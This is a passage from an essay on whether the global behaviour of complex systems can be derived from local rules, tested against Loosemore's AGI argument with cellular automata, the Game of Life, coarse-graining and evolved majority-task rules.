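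*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) applies the idea much more widely. It contains a theorem that no general algorithm can predict an irreducible system much faster than simulating it, but the proof only restates the definition of irreducibility. The paper also claims that living things with several interacting codes are necessarily irreducible. Even if they are, it may still be possible to predict some things worth knowing about them without a full simulation, because the definition concerns their complete state.

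### Weak emergence and missing theories

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau called a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the local rules and the starting conditions. The R-pentomino, a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into stable and repeating pieces and some departing gliders. That number follows from the rules, but people found it by running the pattern.

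Goertzel used a similar idea in the SL4 debate. *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (Wilson, 2005) quotes him as saying that an unpredictable emergent phenomenon is one that people could predict from the parts in principle, but only with an extreme amount of computation. Because Goertzel's definition depends on how much computation is needed, faster computers could make an unpredictable phenomenon predictable. They would not change whether a phenomenon meets Bedau's definition, since it could still be derived only by simulation.

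On both accounts the global behaviour does follow from the local rules. Loosemore's "derivable" must therefore exclude simulation, and he did specify "analytic mathematics". The distinction matters in practice because a designer can use an equation to rule out thousands of designs on paper, but has to simulate designs one at a time. If the machine has to develop by learning, each test could take years.

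Gershenson (2024), in *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that irreducibility may be less of a problem in practice than in theory. Someone who cares about only one context can explore the possibilities systematically and then describe how the system behaves. But the description may become obsolete if the problem changes, and an AGI would constantly face changing problems.

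The weakest meaning of "nobody can derive" is that nobody has found a compact theory yet, which depends on what people know at the time. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered in 1911 that very cold mercury loses all electrical resistance. By the late 1920s physicists knew the rules that electrons obey, but nobody could derive superconductivity from them until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did so in 1957. For those three decades, superconductivity would have looked like a good example of a global regularity that cannot be derived from local rules.

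Loosemore went further, calling the gap "no mere statement of inability" and writing that the function that would generate all of Life's regular forms from its rules "does not exist". Life's undecidability supports him if he meant that no method can settle the fate of every pattern, but not if he meant that no regularity in a complex system can be derived. A short calculation by hand is enough to derive from Life's rules that the blinker repeats every two steps.

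### Two kinds of irreducibility

In March 2008 a blogger who had read Loosemore's chapter asked which of two kinds of impossibility the argument depended on. The first kind concerns mathematical facts that are "irreducible" in the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's sense, meaning that they are true but cannot be proved in formal logic. Chaitin's best-known example is the probability that a randomly generated program will ever stop. This is a definite number, but any given formal system can prove only finitely many of its digits. The second kind, an irreducible computation, is milder because running the computation gives the answer.

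The blogger thought that irreducible computation was the kind that mattered for AI, but that it did not lead to Loosemore's conclusion. A planning program searches a huge number of plans, and if its designers could predict the best one from the program's rules, they would not need the program. So a perfectly logical design can produce results that its designers cannot foresee, and this is no reason to give up logical design. He conceded that a machine has to approximate on hard problems, and that good approximations seldom follow from a statement of the problem. He concluded that AGI would probably need messy, experimental methods, but that logic would still help to describe the task broadly. A commenter added that programmers have known since Turing that they cannot predict the behaviour of programs in general, and that they write working software anyway.

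Loosemore replied that his argument was about mechanisms, not incomputability. He did not want to argue that intelligence must be complex because planning is intractable, since people could answer by pointing to steady progress in planning. He thought a census of all the systems that anyone had called complex would show that their parts tend to interact in "tangled and nonlinear" ways. He admitted that this common feature was very hard to define, and that no fixed list of ingredients always gives rise to complexity. But he argued that a system with many of the ingredients would very probably show some regularities that nobody could analyse. He said that AGI designs tended to acquire the same ingredients, especially once their designers included the way the system develops.

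The reply clears up much of the confusion. On this reading, the theorems about undecidable questions cannot prove premise 1, and it does not matter much that the claim about rule 30 remains unproved. But premise 1 then becomes a generalisation from observed systems, so its strength depends on a survey of those systems, which Loosemore did not supply. He also could not remain as confident as he was in his 2006 statement about Life, because a survey can suggest that a function will be hard to find but not that no such function exists.

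### Simple laws at a larger scale

Two physicists, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, had already carried out something like a census of the 256 elementary automata. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they pointed out that scientists rarely need to predict every detail, and asked whether an automaton that is unpredictable cell by cell might still obey a simple law at a larger scale. They gave a full account of the work in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

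Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with a rougher one. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and used a fixed table to give each block a single colour. They then looked for a new rule that worked on the block colours alone. It had to pass an exact test. Running the original rule for *N* steps and then colouring the blocks had to give the same result as colouring the blocks first and running the new rule for one step. If A is the original rule, B the new one and P the colouring table, then for every possible row *x*:

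P(Aᴺ(*x*)) = B(P(*x*))

Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. A cell becomes black if all three cells in its neighbourhood are black, or if it is white and exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and coloured a block black only if all three of its cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black.

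This can be checked by hand. Under rule 146, three cells in a row can all become black only if the five cells centred on them were all black one step earlier. Those five had to come from seven black cells, and those seven from nine, which make up three black blocks. So a run of black cells loses one cell from each end at every step, and no new run of three or more ever forms. A run of 1,001 black cells with a white cell at each end will have three left after 499 steps, whatever the rest of the row contains. Israeli and Goldenfeld also altered a few cells in a starting row without changing the colour of any block. The changes spread without limit through the fine pattern, but the pattern of blocks stayed the same.

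They found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including rules from the groups that Wolfram suspected of being irreducible. The 16 they could not simplify were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these that swap left with right or black with white. They did not know whether those rules have no simpler version or whether their computers were too slow to find one.

Later work has not settled this. Blocks of seven cells allow 2¹²⁸ possible colouring tables, so Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a program that abandons a table as soon as part of it fails the test. On an ordinary laptop, it searched for every way to turn one elementary rule into another with blocks of up to seven cells. It found 56 new simplifications, none of them at size seven, and still found none for the same 16 rules. Nobody has a method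 for proving that a rule has no coarse-grained version at any size.

The figure of 240 makes the result sound stronger than it is, because some of the simplifications are trivial. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule proved irreducible under the paper's definition, which relies on the rule's ability to run any program. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence white, black, white, black, white. If a table colours that block black and every other block white, the whole row is white after one step and stays white. This simplification passes the test but can be used to predict almost nothing. *Prediction* (2010) goes too far in describing coarse-grained rule 110 as relatively simple and predictable, because other coarse-grained versions keep the rule's difficult behaviour and drop only some redundant detail. With blocks of 12 cells, for example, they eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block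 states.

Neither rule has both an interesting law and a proof of irreducibility, since rule 146 lacks the proof and rule 110 lacks the law. Israeli and Goldenfeld came closer with a 14-colour automaton by Albert and Culik that can imitate every other automaton. They reduced it to a four-colour automaton whose cells never change colour, and which tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. It helped that the original design left part of the rule unspecified, so they could fill it in as they liked.

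They also had a general reason to expect large-scale laws. As the blocks get bigger, the table of what each combination of blocks will do grows enormously, but the same short rule still generates all of it. The table must therefore be full of regularities, which make a simpler description easier to find. With blocks of two cells, they could simplify about a third of the elementary rules. Among random four-colour automata, which have tables of the same size but no short rule behind them, only about one in 16 million could be simplified. They conjectured that almost every automaton has a coarse-grained version at a large enough scale, counting trivial versions as well as useful ones. They had good experimental evidence for this but no proof.

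### Traffic and gases

Rule 184 is a simple model of a one-lane road. Each black cell is a car, which moves one place to the right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and obtained a three-colour automaton that shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The flow on a long road follows an even simpler law once the traffic has settled. If fewer than half the cells contain cars, every car moves at every step. Above that density, the number of empty cells limits the flow. A road 30 per cent full and a road 70 per cent full therefore both carry 30 cars past a given point in 100 steps. *Cellular Automata* (2026) describes the general aim of such work as an equation for how the density of cars, or of anything else that moves without disappearing, changes as they flow from place to place. It adds that a good coarse-grained model often has to reproduce the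 correlations between cells as well as their averages.

The most familiar large-scale laws are those for gases. A small office contains about 10²⁷ molecules of air, and *Prediction* points out that the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The pressure is still easy to derive. Suppose that a molecule of mass *m* bounces between two walls a distance *L* apart at speed *v*. Each impact on one wall transfers a momentum of 2*mv*, and the molecule returns after a time of 2*L*/*v*, so its average force on the wall is *mv*²/*L*. Adding up the forces from *N* molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure:

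*p* = *Nm*⟨*v*²⟩ / *V*

Here *V* is the volume of the room and ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of *v*² over all the molecules. At a fixed temperature this average stays the same, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. Robert Boyle found this law by experiment in the seventeenth century, long before anyone could derive it.

Loosemore could fairly object that a gas is an easy case. Its molecules hardly affect one another between collisions, they do not adapt, and their individual differences cancel out in the average. The parts of a mind presumably do not cancel out like this, since what one part does may matter a great deal to the others. Rule 146 is a better counterexample to a sweeping version of premise 1, because its law holds exactly for every starting row, not just on average. Its cells do not learn either, but neither do the cells in the Game of Life, which Loosemore used as his simplest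 example.

Premise 1 still holds in its modest form, that some regularities resist derivation. Israeli and Goldenfeld's results undermine the step from "nobody can predict the details" to "nobody can derive the global behaviour", because a system with unpredictable details can still follow a simple large-scale law. Loosemore took that step when he wrote, in the voice of an imaginary complexity theorist, that the global "seems to be impossible to derive from the local".

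But the large-scale law may not be the one wanted. Israeli and Goldenfeld took each rule as they found it and searched for any table that passed their test. They could choose among the laws a rule happened to obey, but they could not make it obey a different one. An AGI designer starts with a particular behaviour and needs a mechanism whose laws include it. Unlike a physicist, the designer can reject a mechanism like rule 30 and look for one like rule 146. Wilson was counting on this freedom. He wanted only to show that an AGI's goals would stay within certain bounds, without predicting its individual thoughts. That coarse-grained question is much less ambitious than predicting everything the machine will do, but in 2005 nobody had a design for which they could answer it.

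## The comparison with Conway's Game of Life

Loosemore thought it unreasonable to suppose that Conway could have started with a list of patterns he wanted to see on his grid, such as gliders and glider guns, and worked back to rules that would produce them. In October 2007, Loosemore told the agi list that his chapter was all about whether this could be done, and that this was the only issue in it he wanted to defend.

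Two years earlier, Loosemore had asked only whether equations could generate all the game's regular forms from its rules. That is a forward problem, and engineers can often leave such problems unsolved because they don't need to predict everything a machine will do. But they do have to choose its parts, so the later question suits Loosemore's argument better.

### Newton and the planets

For contrast, Loosemore cited Newton, who worked back from the planets' orbits to the inverse-square law of gravity. He thought Newton could do this only because the relation between force and orbit is compact. He asked the list to imagine that the orbits had some bizarre shape that resulted from exchanges between five million species of subatomic particles and that only a simulation could reveal. Newton would then have had no way to form a hypothesis to test.

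For circular orbits, deriving the law from the planets' motions takes two lines of algebra. A planet at distance *r* from the Sun that takes a time *T* to go round accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²*r*/*T*². Kepler had found that *T*² is proportional to *r*³, so the acceleration must be proportional to *r*/*r*³, or 1/*r*². Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth and takes 11.86 years to go round. Its acceleration should therefore be 5.2/11.86², or 0.037, times the Earth's. The inverse-square law gives the same ratio, since 1/5.2² is also 0.037.

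Nobody has anything like this for the Game of Life as a whole. Loosemore went further, saying that a compact way to derive the patterns from Conway's rules would have given some hope of working back from the patterns to the rules, and that there was no hope without one.

### Whether running the game explains it

One member of the list objected to the comparison because players of the Game of Life start with the rules, while astronomers started with the behaviour. Loosemore replied that a proper explanation has to go in both directions. He was more annoyed with someone he called Josh, almost certainly J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who went by that name. According to Loosemore, Hall kept insisting that running many simulations and searching them for patterns is the same as explaining or predicting the patterns.

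Loosemore said that scientists do not normally use "explanation" in this way, and that such an explanation would not have helped Conway. If Conway could connect rules with patterns only by running the rules, he could not have worked back from the patterns he wanted to rules that would produce them.

Hall's view is right about the glider, because the four steps in the background section prove that it will travel for ever on an empty grid. But the proof starts from the glider. Loosemore was right that someone who had only the rules would not learn from it that a five-cell traveller exists, or where to look for one, and a designer needs to know that sort of thing. He was wrong, though, to call simulation "completely useless" for choosing rules, because a designer who cannot derive a rule can try one, see what happens and try another.

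### How Conway found his rules

Conway worked in this way. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, wrote that Conway chose the rules "after a long period of experimentation" to meet three conditions. No starting pattern should have a simple proof that it can grow without limit. Some patterns should still appear to grow without limit. And some simple patterns should keep changing for a long time before they die out, settle down or start to repeat.

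Conway set these conditions because he wanted a system that could act as a universal computer, with much simpler rules than John von Neumann's system from the 1950s, which had 29 states per cell. Conway and Khovanova say in *The Sexual Side of Life* that the search took about 18 months. Thomas (2002), who interviewed Conway, says in *Games, Life and the Game of Life* that it took two years of tea and coffee breaks. Conway and a group of mostly graduate students played with counters on a Go board. If populations kept dying off, the next day they slightly weakened the death rule or strengthened the birth rule. A biography by J. J. O'Connor and E. F. Robertson, quoted in Stanford University's *The Game of Life*, says that they also tried triangular and hexagonal grids, and covered "acres of squared paper".

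Near the end of their search, Conway's group had given up on two states and were using three. A cell was either empty or one of two sexes, which they called actresses and bishops. Three parents of mixed sex had a child of whichever sex was in the minority, and a cell that touched none of the opposite sex died. Populations collapsed too fast under these rules, so the group let three parents of the same sex have a child of the other sex. That made births too easy, so they added a rule that any cell touching fewer than two occupied cells died. A cell's sex now affected only the sex of its children, so they removed the sexes, which left the rules of the Game of Life.

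Conway's group discovered the gliders. Conway told Thomas that once they found this system, they stopped trying other rules because it behaved as they wanted. Gliders could carry a computer's signals, and within weeks the group had nearly all the other parts, but not a source of gliders. Gardner reports that Conway conjectured that no pattern could grow without limit, and offered $50 to whoever settled the question by the end of 1970. In the 2002 interview, Conway remembered the prize as a way of advertising for a glider gun. On either account, Conway did not know whether the rules he had chosen allowed a glider gun. A group at MIT led by Bill Gosper found one that November.

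Conway did not derive his rules from a list of patterns, and Loosemore was right that it would be odd to imagine him doing so. But he did have a global result in mind, and he reached it with a small group of people, some counters and a lot of paper. He also learned from his failures, since he knew that births were too easy when a population exploded and too hard when it collapsed. In Loosemore's concept-builder story, by contrast, a near miss looks no better than any other failure.

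The target may have been easy to meet, since other rules meet it too. In *X-Rule’s Precursor is also Logically Universal*, Wuensche (2016) picked a rule from a computer-sorted sample because gliders formed in it spontaneously, and it also turned out to support logic circuits. *Further Notes on the Game of Three-Dimensional Life* lists four promising rules for a grid of cubes. If only one rule in a trillion had supported a computer, Conway's coffee breaks would not have given him enough time to find it.

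Conway's first condition also makes the Game of Life a poor guide to how common underivable behaviour is. He was looking for rules that resist simple proofs, and Gardner says he wanted behaviour "both interesting and unpredictable". Loosemore then used the game to illustrate unpredictability, but an engineer who wanted a reliable machine would have rejected its rules.

### Working back from the glider

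In the family of rules Conway settled on, a cell's next state depends only on whether it is live now and how many of its eight neighbours are live. Each rule is a table with 18 yes-or-no entries. For each number of live neighbours from 0 to 8, one entry determines whether a dead cell becomes live and another determines whether a live cell survives. There are therefore 2¹⁸, or 262,144, such rules.

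Even a vague target settles some of the entries. Suppose the designer wants patterns that can travel across the grid, but does not want populations to race outwards all the time:

- Births with no live neighbours would fill an empty grid in one step.
- Births with one live neighbour would make every population spread. The empty cell diagonally above and to the left of the first live cell in the top row touches only that cell, so it would become live at once.
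- Births with two live neighbours are nearly as bad, as Conway and Khovanova explain. If two live cells sit side by side on the edge of a population, with no others beside them, the two cells just outside them each touch both. The pair produces another pair one row further out, which produces another, and the population is off a 19-by-19 Go board after nine or ten moves.
- Births with three live neighbours have to be allowed. An empty cell just outside a rectangle touches at most three cells inside it, so without these births no pattern could ever leave the rectangle it started in.

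These short arguments lead from the wanted global behaviour to local rules, and reduce the candidates to 2¹⁴, or 16,384. There are only a few of them, though, and Conway's group found the rest of the rule by playing.

Now suppose the designer has a drawing of the glider at every step, like the one in the background section. Between the start and step 1, the glider's top cell has one live neighbour and dies, while live cells with two or three live neighbours survive. The dead cell in the middle has five live neighbours and stays dead. The two cells that become live have three live neighbours each, and the other dead cells, which have none, one or two, stay dead. This step settles eight entries. Between steps 1 and 2, a live cell with four live neighbours dies and a dead cell with four stays dead, which settles two more. The next two steps mirror the first two, so they settle no further entries.

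| Live neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead cell becomes live | no | no | no | yes | no | no | open | open | open |
| Live cell survives | open | no | yes | yes | no | open | open | open | open |

The eight open entries leave 2⁸, or 256, rules. All of them have the glider, and Conway's is the one with "no" in every open entry. The designer can find these rules in a few minutes without running anything.

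The same method quickly shows that some targets are impossible. Suppose the designer wants a single live cell that moves one place to the right at every step. Rules in this family only count live neighbours, and the dead cells to the left and right of the live cell each have one, so no rule can bring the cell on the right to life without doing the same on the left.

Loosemore compared Newton's achievement to seeing the patterns in the Game of Life without knowing how it works and "somehow" deducing the rules. Deducing them is easy for anyone who can watch individual cells and knows that the rule counts neighbours. A few screens of a busy grid would be enough to fill in most of the rule table, but they still could not predict what the grid would look like ten thousand steps later. Deducing rules from behaviour and predicting behaviour from rules are therefore less closely linked than Loosemore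 believed.

The calculation depends on knowing the family of rules. If a rule could respond to the exact arrangement of a cell and its neighbours, its table would have 2⁹, or 512, entries. The glider fits inside a three-by-three square at every step, so only 25 neighbourhoods overlap it. Its four phases and the empty neighbourhood fix at most 101 entries, which leaves at least 2⁴¹¹ rules that produce the glider, a number with 124 digits. Someone designing a mind has no agreed family of mechanisms to start from.

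### Targets that name no cells

"Patterns that build other patterns" is a much harder target than the glider because it does not specify any particular cells. HighLife, one of the 256 rules with the glider, differs from Conway's rule only in that a dead cell with six live neighbours also becomes live. It has a small pattern that makes copies of itself along a diagonal. Nobody has found a self-copying pattern that small in the Game of Life. The two rule tables give no obvious sign that one rule should have such a pattern and the other should not, and people found HighLife's by running the rule.

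A designer can sometimes make a target like this easier by choosing a different family of rules. In his follow-up column, Gardner described a rule that Edward Fredkin discovered in about 1960. A cell is live at the next step if an odd number of the four cells above, below, left and right of it are live now, and dead otherwise. One live cell becomes four, each one place away from the original. At the next step, cells next to two or four of these stay dead because those numbers are even, so only the four cells two places away from the original are live. The copies are four places away after four steps, eight after eight steps, and so on.

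Under this rule, live cells affect one another only by cancelling out in the same way, so every cell in a larger pattern also makes four copies of itself. Once the distance is greater than the size of the pattern, there are four separate copies of the whole pattern. This derivation of self-copying from a local rule is complete, but the copying is trivial, since every pattern does it and none of them can build anything else.

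Von Neumann also wanted his machine to build whatever another pattern described, including a copy of itself, and he designed the cells for that purpose. Conway told Thomas that whenever von Neumann wanted a new ability, such as sending messages, he "added a few more states and gave himself that ability". Conway called the resulting list of rules "a real mess", but it worked. According to Gardner, von Neumann proved that a pattern of about 200,000 cells would reproduce itself.

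Von Neumann's work answers Loosemore's question more directly than Conway's does. Von Neumann started from what he wanted patterns to do and devised local rules that let them do it. He could do this because he gave the states specific functions and could reason about how those functions combined, much as an engineer reasons about a circuit. Conway's search was harder because he wanted the same result from two states and a very short rule. Von Neumann's machine does not depend on any unexplained regularity, so it is not complex in Loosemore's sense. Loosemore could raise this as an objection, but it also means that a designer who is free to choose the rules can sometimes reach an ambitious global target without complexity.

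Intelligence is the same kind of target as von Neumann's. People can describe what an intelligent machine should do, in situations that nobody has listed in advance, but no one can draw its internal states step by step. A complete record of the activity in a living brain would make the problem more like the glider's, because researchers could try to infer the rules from it. They would then be copying an existing mind, which is close to what Loosemore recommended.

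Intelligence is also vaguer than self-reproduction. Von Neumann could state exactly what his machine had to do and prove that it would do it. Wang and Goertzel's broad definition of AGI gives a designer a much less exact requirement to prove a design against.

### Building with the rules fixed

People have made most inventions in the Game of Life since 1970 by keeping Conway's rules and looking for starting patterns that do something useful. Wolfram's *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century* (2025) traces the history of these inventions, which include clocks, logic gates and computers.

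The first glider gun came partly from observation and partly from design. People who ran the R-pentomino noticed that a structure they named the queen bee appeared at step 785. It moved in a fairly orderly way for a while, then decayed. When they added two small stable blocks, it shuttled back and forth indefinitely. Two of these shuttles can collide so that each collision produces a glider, which makes a gun.

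With guns available, builders could plan much larger machines. One of these calculates prime numbers using the sieve of Eratosthenes. For each number *n*, a small spaceship is due to leave the machine at step 100 + 120*n*, but streams of gliders, which stand for the multiples of smaller numbers, destroy it if *n* is not prime. A spaceship therefore comes out at step 940, for 7, but not at steps 1,060, 1,180 or 1,300, for 8, 9 and 10. This is top-down design, and it works inside Loosemore's own example. Wolfram says that builders have to keep the game's irreducibility "bottled up". They use parts whose behaviour they know and make sure that the parts meet only at the right places and times.

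The parts were harder to derive. Players found four kinds of spaceship in 1970 and no more until 1989. No one found an oscillator that repeats every 19 steps until 2023. Wolfram thinks these discoveries took so long because nobody could work out in advance which patterns would exist, so computers had to search for them. He estimates from descriptions of recent discoveries that search has become the main way of finding new structures. Builders also often design a framework and use a search to fill a gap in it.

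Programmers who write an AI are in the same position as these builders. They arrange parts that obey known rules, and they do not choose the laws of physics or, usually, the processor's instructions. On this view, Loosemore compared AI designers to Conway when he should have compared them to the people who built the prime calculator.

But someone who builds a program on top of fixed rules may still have to choose rules for the program itself. In the 1990s someone built a pattern, 499 cells on each side, that behaves like a single cell of the Game of Life. A grid tiled with these patterns runs the game on a larger scale. A builder could also make large cells that follow some other rule, and would then have to choose that rule, even though the underlying rules had not changed. An AI programmer who writes rules for how concepts form, compete and combine, hoping that intelligence will emerge,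 faces a choice like Conway's.

The builders' machines also usually depend on an otherwise empty grid, because a single stray cell can wreck them. In 2021 a blogger asked whether someone who controlled only one small corner of an enormous grid, with the rest filled at random, could make the whole grid eventually show a smiley face. Experienced players answered that the random part would soon settle into small scattered debris. Nobody knew how to clear the debris or had shown that clearing it was impossible, although by that October the players' experiments looked more promising. An AGI would also have to work in surroundings that its designers had not cleared.

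The strength of the comparison with Conway therefore depends on the design. In the logic-based systems that Loosemore criticised, the programmer decides what each symbol means and what each operation does, just as the builder of the prime calculator decided what each stream of gliders was for. In a system that develops its own concepts over years of experience, the programmer chooses only how concepts form and change, and has to wait to see which concepts appear. Loosemore expected any real AGI to be of this second kind, because it would have to learn. The prime calculator does not learn, so its success does not show that he was wrong.

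## Finding local rules for a chosen global result: methods, successes and limits

In April 2008 Loosemore published an essay on his website that listed four features of troublesome systems. Their parts have memory, change in character over time, have individual identities that affect how they interact, and are described by deeply nonlinear functions. He wrote that nobody understands any system whose parts have all four features, and that "no engineer has ever tried" to make an artificial one conform to an overall behaviour chosen in advance. One member of the agi list replied that many AI programs had all four and worked roughly as planned, and later gave Google's computers as an example. By that member's account, Loosemore then narrowed his claim to powerful AGI systems.

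By 2008 engineers had been trying for more than ten years to find local rules that would produce chosen global results, though mostly in systems with only one or two of the four features. Some searched for rules by simulated evolution. Others wrote compilers, programs that turn a description of the result into rules for the parts. More recently, researchers have trained local rules the way they train neural networks. All of this work tests premise 3, because in each case the researchers started with the global behaviour and ended up with the rules.

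### Evolving rules for the majority task

In the majority task, the cells in a ring, each black or white, must all turn black if more than half start black, and all turn white if fewer than half do. This is trivial for a program that can count the cells, but hard for a cellular automaton, because each cell responds only to a few neighbours and no cell holds the total. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) calls working out a local rule from a wanted global behaviour "extremely difficult" in general, and adds that people can test every possible rule only when the neighbourhoods are very small.

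The obvious rule is for each cell to take the majority colour among itself and the three cells on either side. This fails completely, because small patches turn solid black or white and then the borders between them freeze. A black cell next to a white patch has three white cells on one side and three black cells on the other. Its own colour gives black a majority of four to three, so it stays black. The white cell across the border stays white for the same reason.

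Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, describe a search for better rules with the same seven-cell neighbourhood. Such a rule is a table of 2⁷, or 128, entries, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible rules. The search began with 100 random tables and ran each on 100 random rows of 149 cells. A table's score was the share of rows that it turned entirely to the right colour within 298 steps. For each new generation, the program kept the best 20 tables unchanged and made the other 80 by joining the beginning of one good table to the end of another and then flipping about two entries at random. After 100 generations it had tried about 8,000 tables. The researchers repeated the experiment 300 times, trying about 2.4 million of the possible tables in total.

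In 11 runs, the best rules turned nearly every row the same colour, which is right half the time. In 280 runs, they did this unless the row contained a long enough block of the other colour, which they then expanded. One rule, for example, turned everything black unless the row contained at least eight adjacent white cells. Such blocks are more common in rows with a white majority, so this strategy works fairly well on rows of 149 cells. A much longer row is likely to contain such a block whichever colour has the majority, and then the rule is right little more than half the time.

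Only nine runs produced rules that compare quantities across the whole ring. Under the best of these rules, areas that are mostly one colour turn entirely that colour. The border stays still where black lies to the left of white, but where white lies to the left of black, a checkerboard pattern appears and spreads in both directions at the same speed. If it starts between a white block of 40 cells and a black block of 60, its left edge crosses the white block before its right edge crosses the black one, so the white block disappears and the black block spreads over the checkerboard. This repeats with larger and larger blocks until one colour fills the ring.

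Other researchers then improved on this score. Andre and colleagues evolved their tables with genetic programming, a related method, and used about 2,500 times as much computation. Juillé and Pollack rewarded starting rows for telling good rules from bad ones, so that the tests improved along with the rules. Crutchfield and colleagues give these results for random starting rows, most of which are close to half black and therefore hard to classify:

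| Rule | Origin | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority vote | written by hand | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Block expansion | evolved | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Checkerboard | evolved | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Andre and colleagues | evolved | 82.8% | 76.5% | 72.3% |
| Juillé and Pollack | evolved | 86.3% | 82.2% | 80.4% |

*Gene Expression Programming*, which describes another evolutionary method, reports rules that get about 82.5 per cent of rows right and beat every rule written by a person. Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed the best known of the human rules to study reliable computation, not to find majorities. It behaves very much like the checkerboard rule, and it loses less accuracy on longer rows than Juillé and Pollack's rule does.

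Researchers came to understand how the checkerboard rule works, although nobody had derived it. Crutchfield and colleagues treated the moving borders as particles, listed what happens when each kind meets another, and used the list to predict how often a rule would succeed. For most of the rules they checked, the prediction was within a few percentage points of the real score. Conway's search by hand had already shown that people can find a rule without deriving it. The checkerboard rule shows that they can also explain such a rule afterwards, at a level of description nobody had in mind when the search began.

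The other 280 runs give Loosemore's argument more support. Block expansion typically scored about 90 per cent during the search, when many of the rows had large majorities, but fell to chance on long rows. Loosemore had warned, without giving an example, that a design could pass every small test and fail at full scale. Block expansion is such a design, and the search produced it in more than nine out of ten runs.

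### Why no rule is perfect

Land and Belew had trouble evolving better rules and, according to *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014), began to wonder whether a perfect one existed. In 1995 they proved that no two-state rule with a fixed neighbourhood can do the majority task correctly on rings of every size. A short argument shows why. Suppose that a perfect rule exists, and put a single black cell in a long white row. After one step, there are three possibilities:

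- The black cell has vanished. Then take a row in which a long black block fills slightly less than half the ring, and scattered single black cells bring the total to slightly more than half. One step later the single cells have gone, while the block has gained or lost only a few cells at its ends. With enough single cells, the majority is now white, and the rule will go on to give the wrong answer.
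- The black cell has become two or more. Then take a similar row with slightly less than half its cells black. The single cells multiply and create a black majority, which is also wrong.
- There is still exactly one black cell. Then there will be exactly one at every later step too, and the row will never turn white.

The last case suggests looking at rules that keep the number of black cells constant. Capcarrère and Sipper (2001), in *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata*, proved that an automaton must keep this number constant to classify density. Turning a mixed row all black or all white would change the number, so the automaton has to give its answer in some other form.

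This argument gets most of the way from a wanted global behaviour to a local rule by deduction. Only five of the 256 elementary rules keep the number of black cells constant in every row. One changes nothing and two just shift the whole row sideways, which leaves rule 184, the traffic rule, and its mirror image. Rule 184 treats black cells as cars, and it spreads them out until no two are adjacent if the ring is less than half full, or until no two gaps are adjacent if it is more than half full. Two adjacent black cells in the final row therefore show that black had the majority. The method is always right and takes at most about half as many steps as there are cells. However, researchers had already noticed this in 1996, five years before the proof that would have led them to it.

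A second rule can turn this answer into the original one. Fukś, in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, showed that the task has a perfect solution if the cells follow rule 184 first and then rule 232, a majority vote among three cells. Here is the second stage on a ring of nine cells, four of them black (the two ends of each line are neighbours):

```
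after rule 184   #.#.#.#..
step 1           .#.#.#...
step 2           ..#.#....
step 3           ...#.....
step 4           .........
```

The pair of white cells grows by one cell at each end until it fills the ring. Fukś arrived at this solution by choosing two familiar rules and proving by exact calculation that they work together, rather than by searching. But, as Crutchfield and colleagues point out, something outside the cells has to count the steps and switch all the cells to the second rule at once.

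Random choices can replace this central clock. In the traffic-majority rules, each cell decides at random at every step whether to follow rule 184 or a majority vote. Following rule 184 more often makes the result more accurate but slower to reach, so a designer can get as close to perfect accuracy as desired by accepting a longer wait. Land and Belew proved perfection impossible only for fixed two-state rules, and designers got past that limit by changing the family of rules or the form of the answer.

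### Compiling a description into rules

Radhika Nagpal avoided searching in her 2001 MIT doctoral thesis. She simulated a sheet of thousands of identical cells that can communicate only with nearby cells and can fold the sheet where they lie. The user describes a shape as a series of origami folds, and a compiler turns the series into one program that every cell runs.

One of the basic folds brings a corner of the sheet onto another corner. The crease is the line of points equally far from both corners, and the cells can find it without a map. The cell at the first corner sends out a 0. Its neighbours pass on a 1, their neighbours pass on a 2, and every cell keeps the lowest number that reaches it. The second corner sends out a separate signal in the same way. A cell whose two numbers match lies on the crease and folds. Counting cells measures distance only roughly, so the crease is slightly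 ragged, but it gets straighter if each cell has more neighbours.

Nagpal's language has six kinds of fold, which are enough for any ruler-and-compass construction. The user still has to know a folding sequence for the shape. The compiler does the rest automatically, and geometry explains why this works.

Daniel Yamins, who worked with Nagpal at Harvard, asked which global patterns local rules can produce. He published his answer at about the time Loosemore was writing his essay. In his model, agents stand in a line, and each sees only a fixed number of places to either side. A rule must bring the line to the chosen pattern from any starting state and then keep it there.

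Yamins found that the pattern has to be locally checkable, meaning that if every agent's surroundings look right, the whole line must be right. The repeating pattern black, white, white passes this test even if agents see only one place each way, because a line must repeat correctly if every group of three neighbours is one of the three groups that occur in the pattern. A pattern whose left half is black and right half is white fails. If the border is in the wrong place, every agent still sees either one colour or an ordinary border, as it would in the correct line, so an agent that stays still in the correct line will stay still in this one too.

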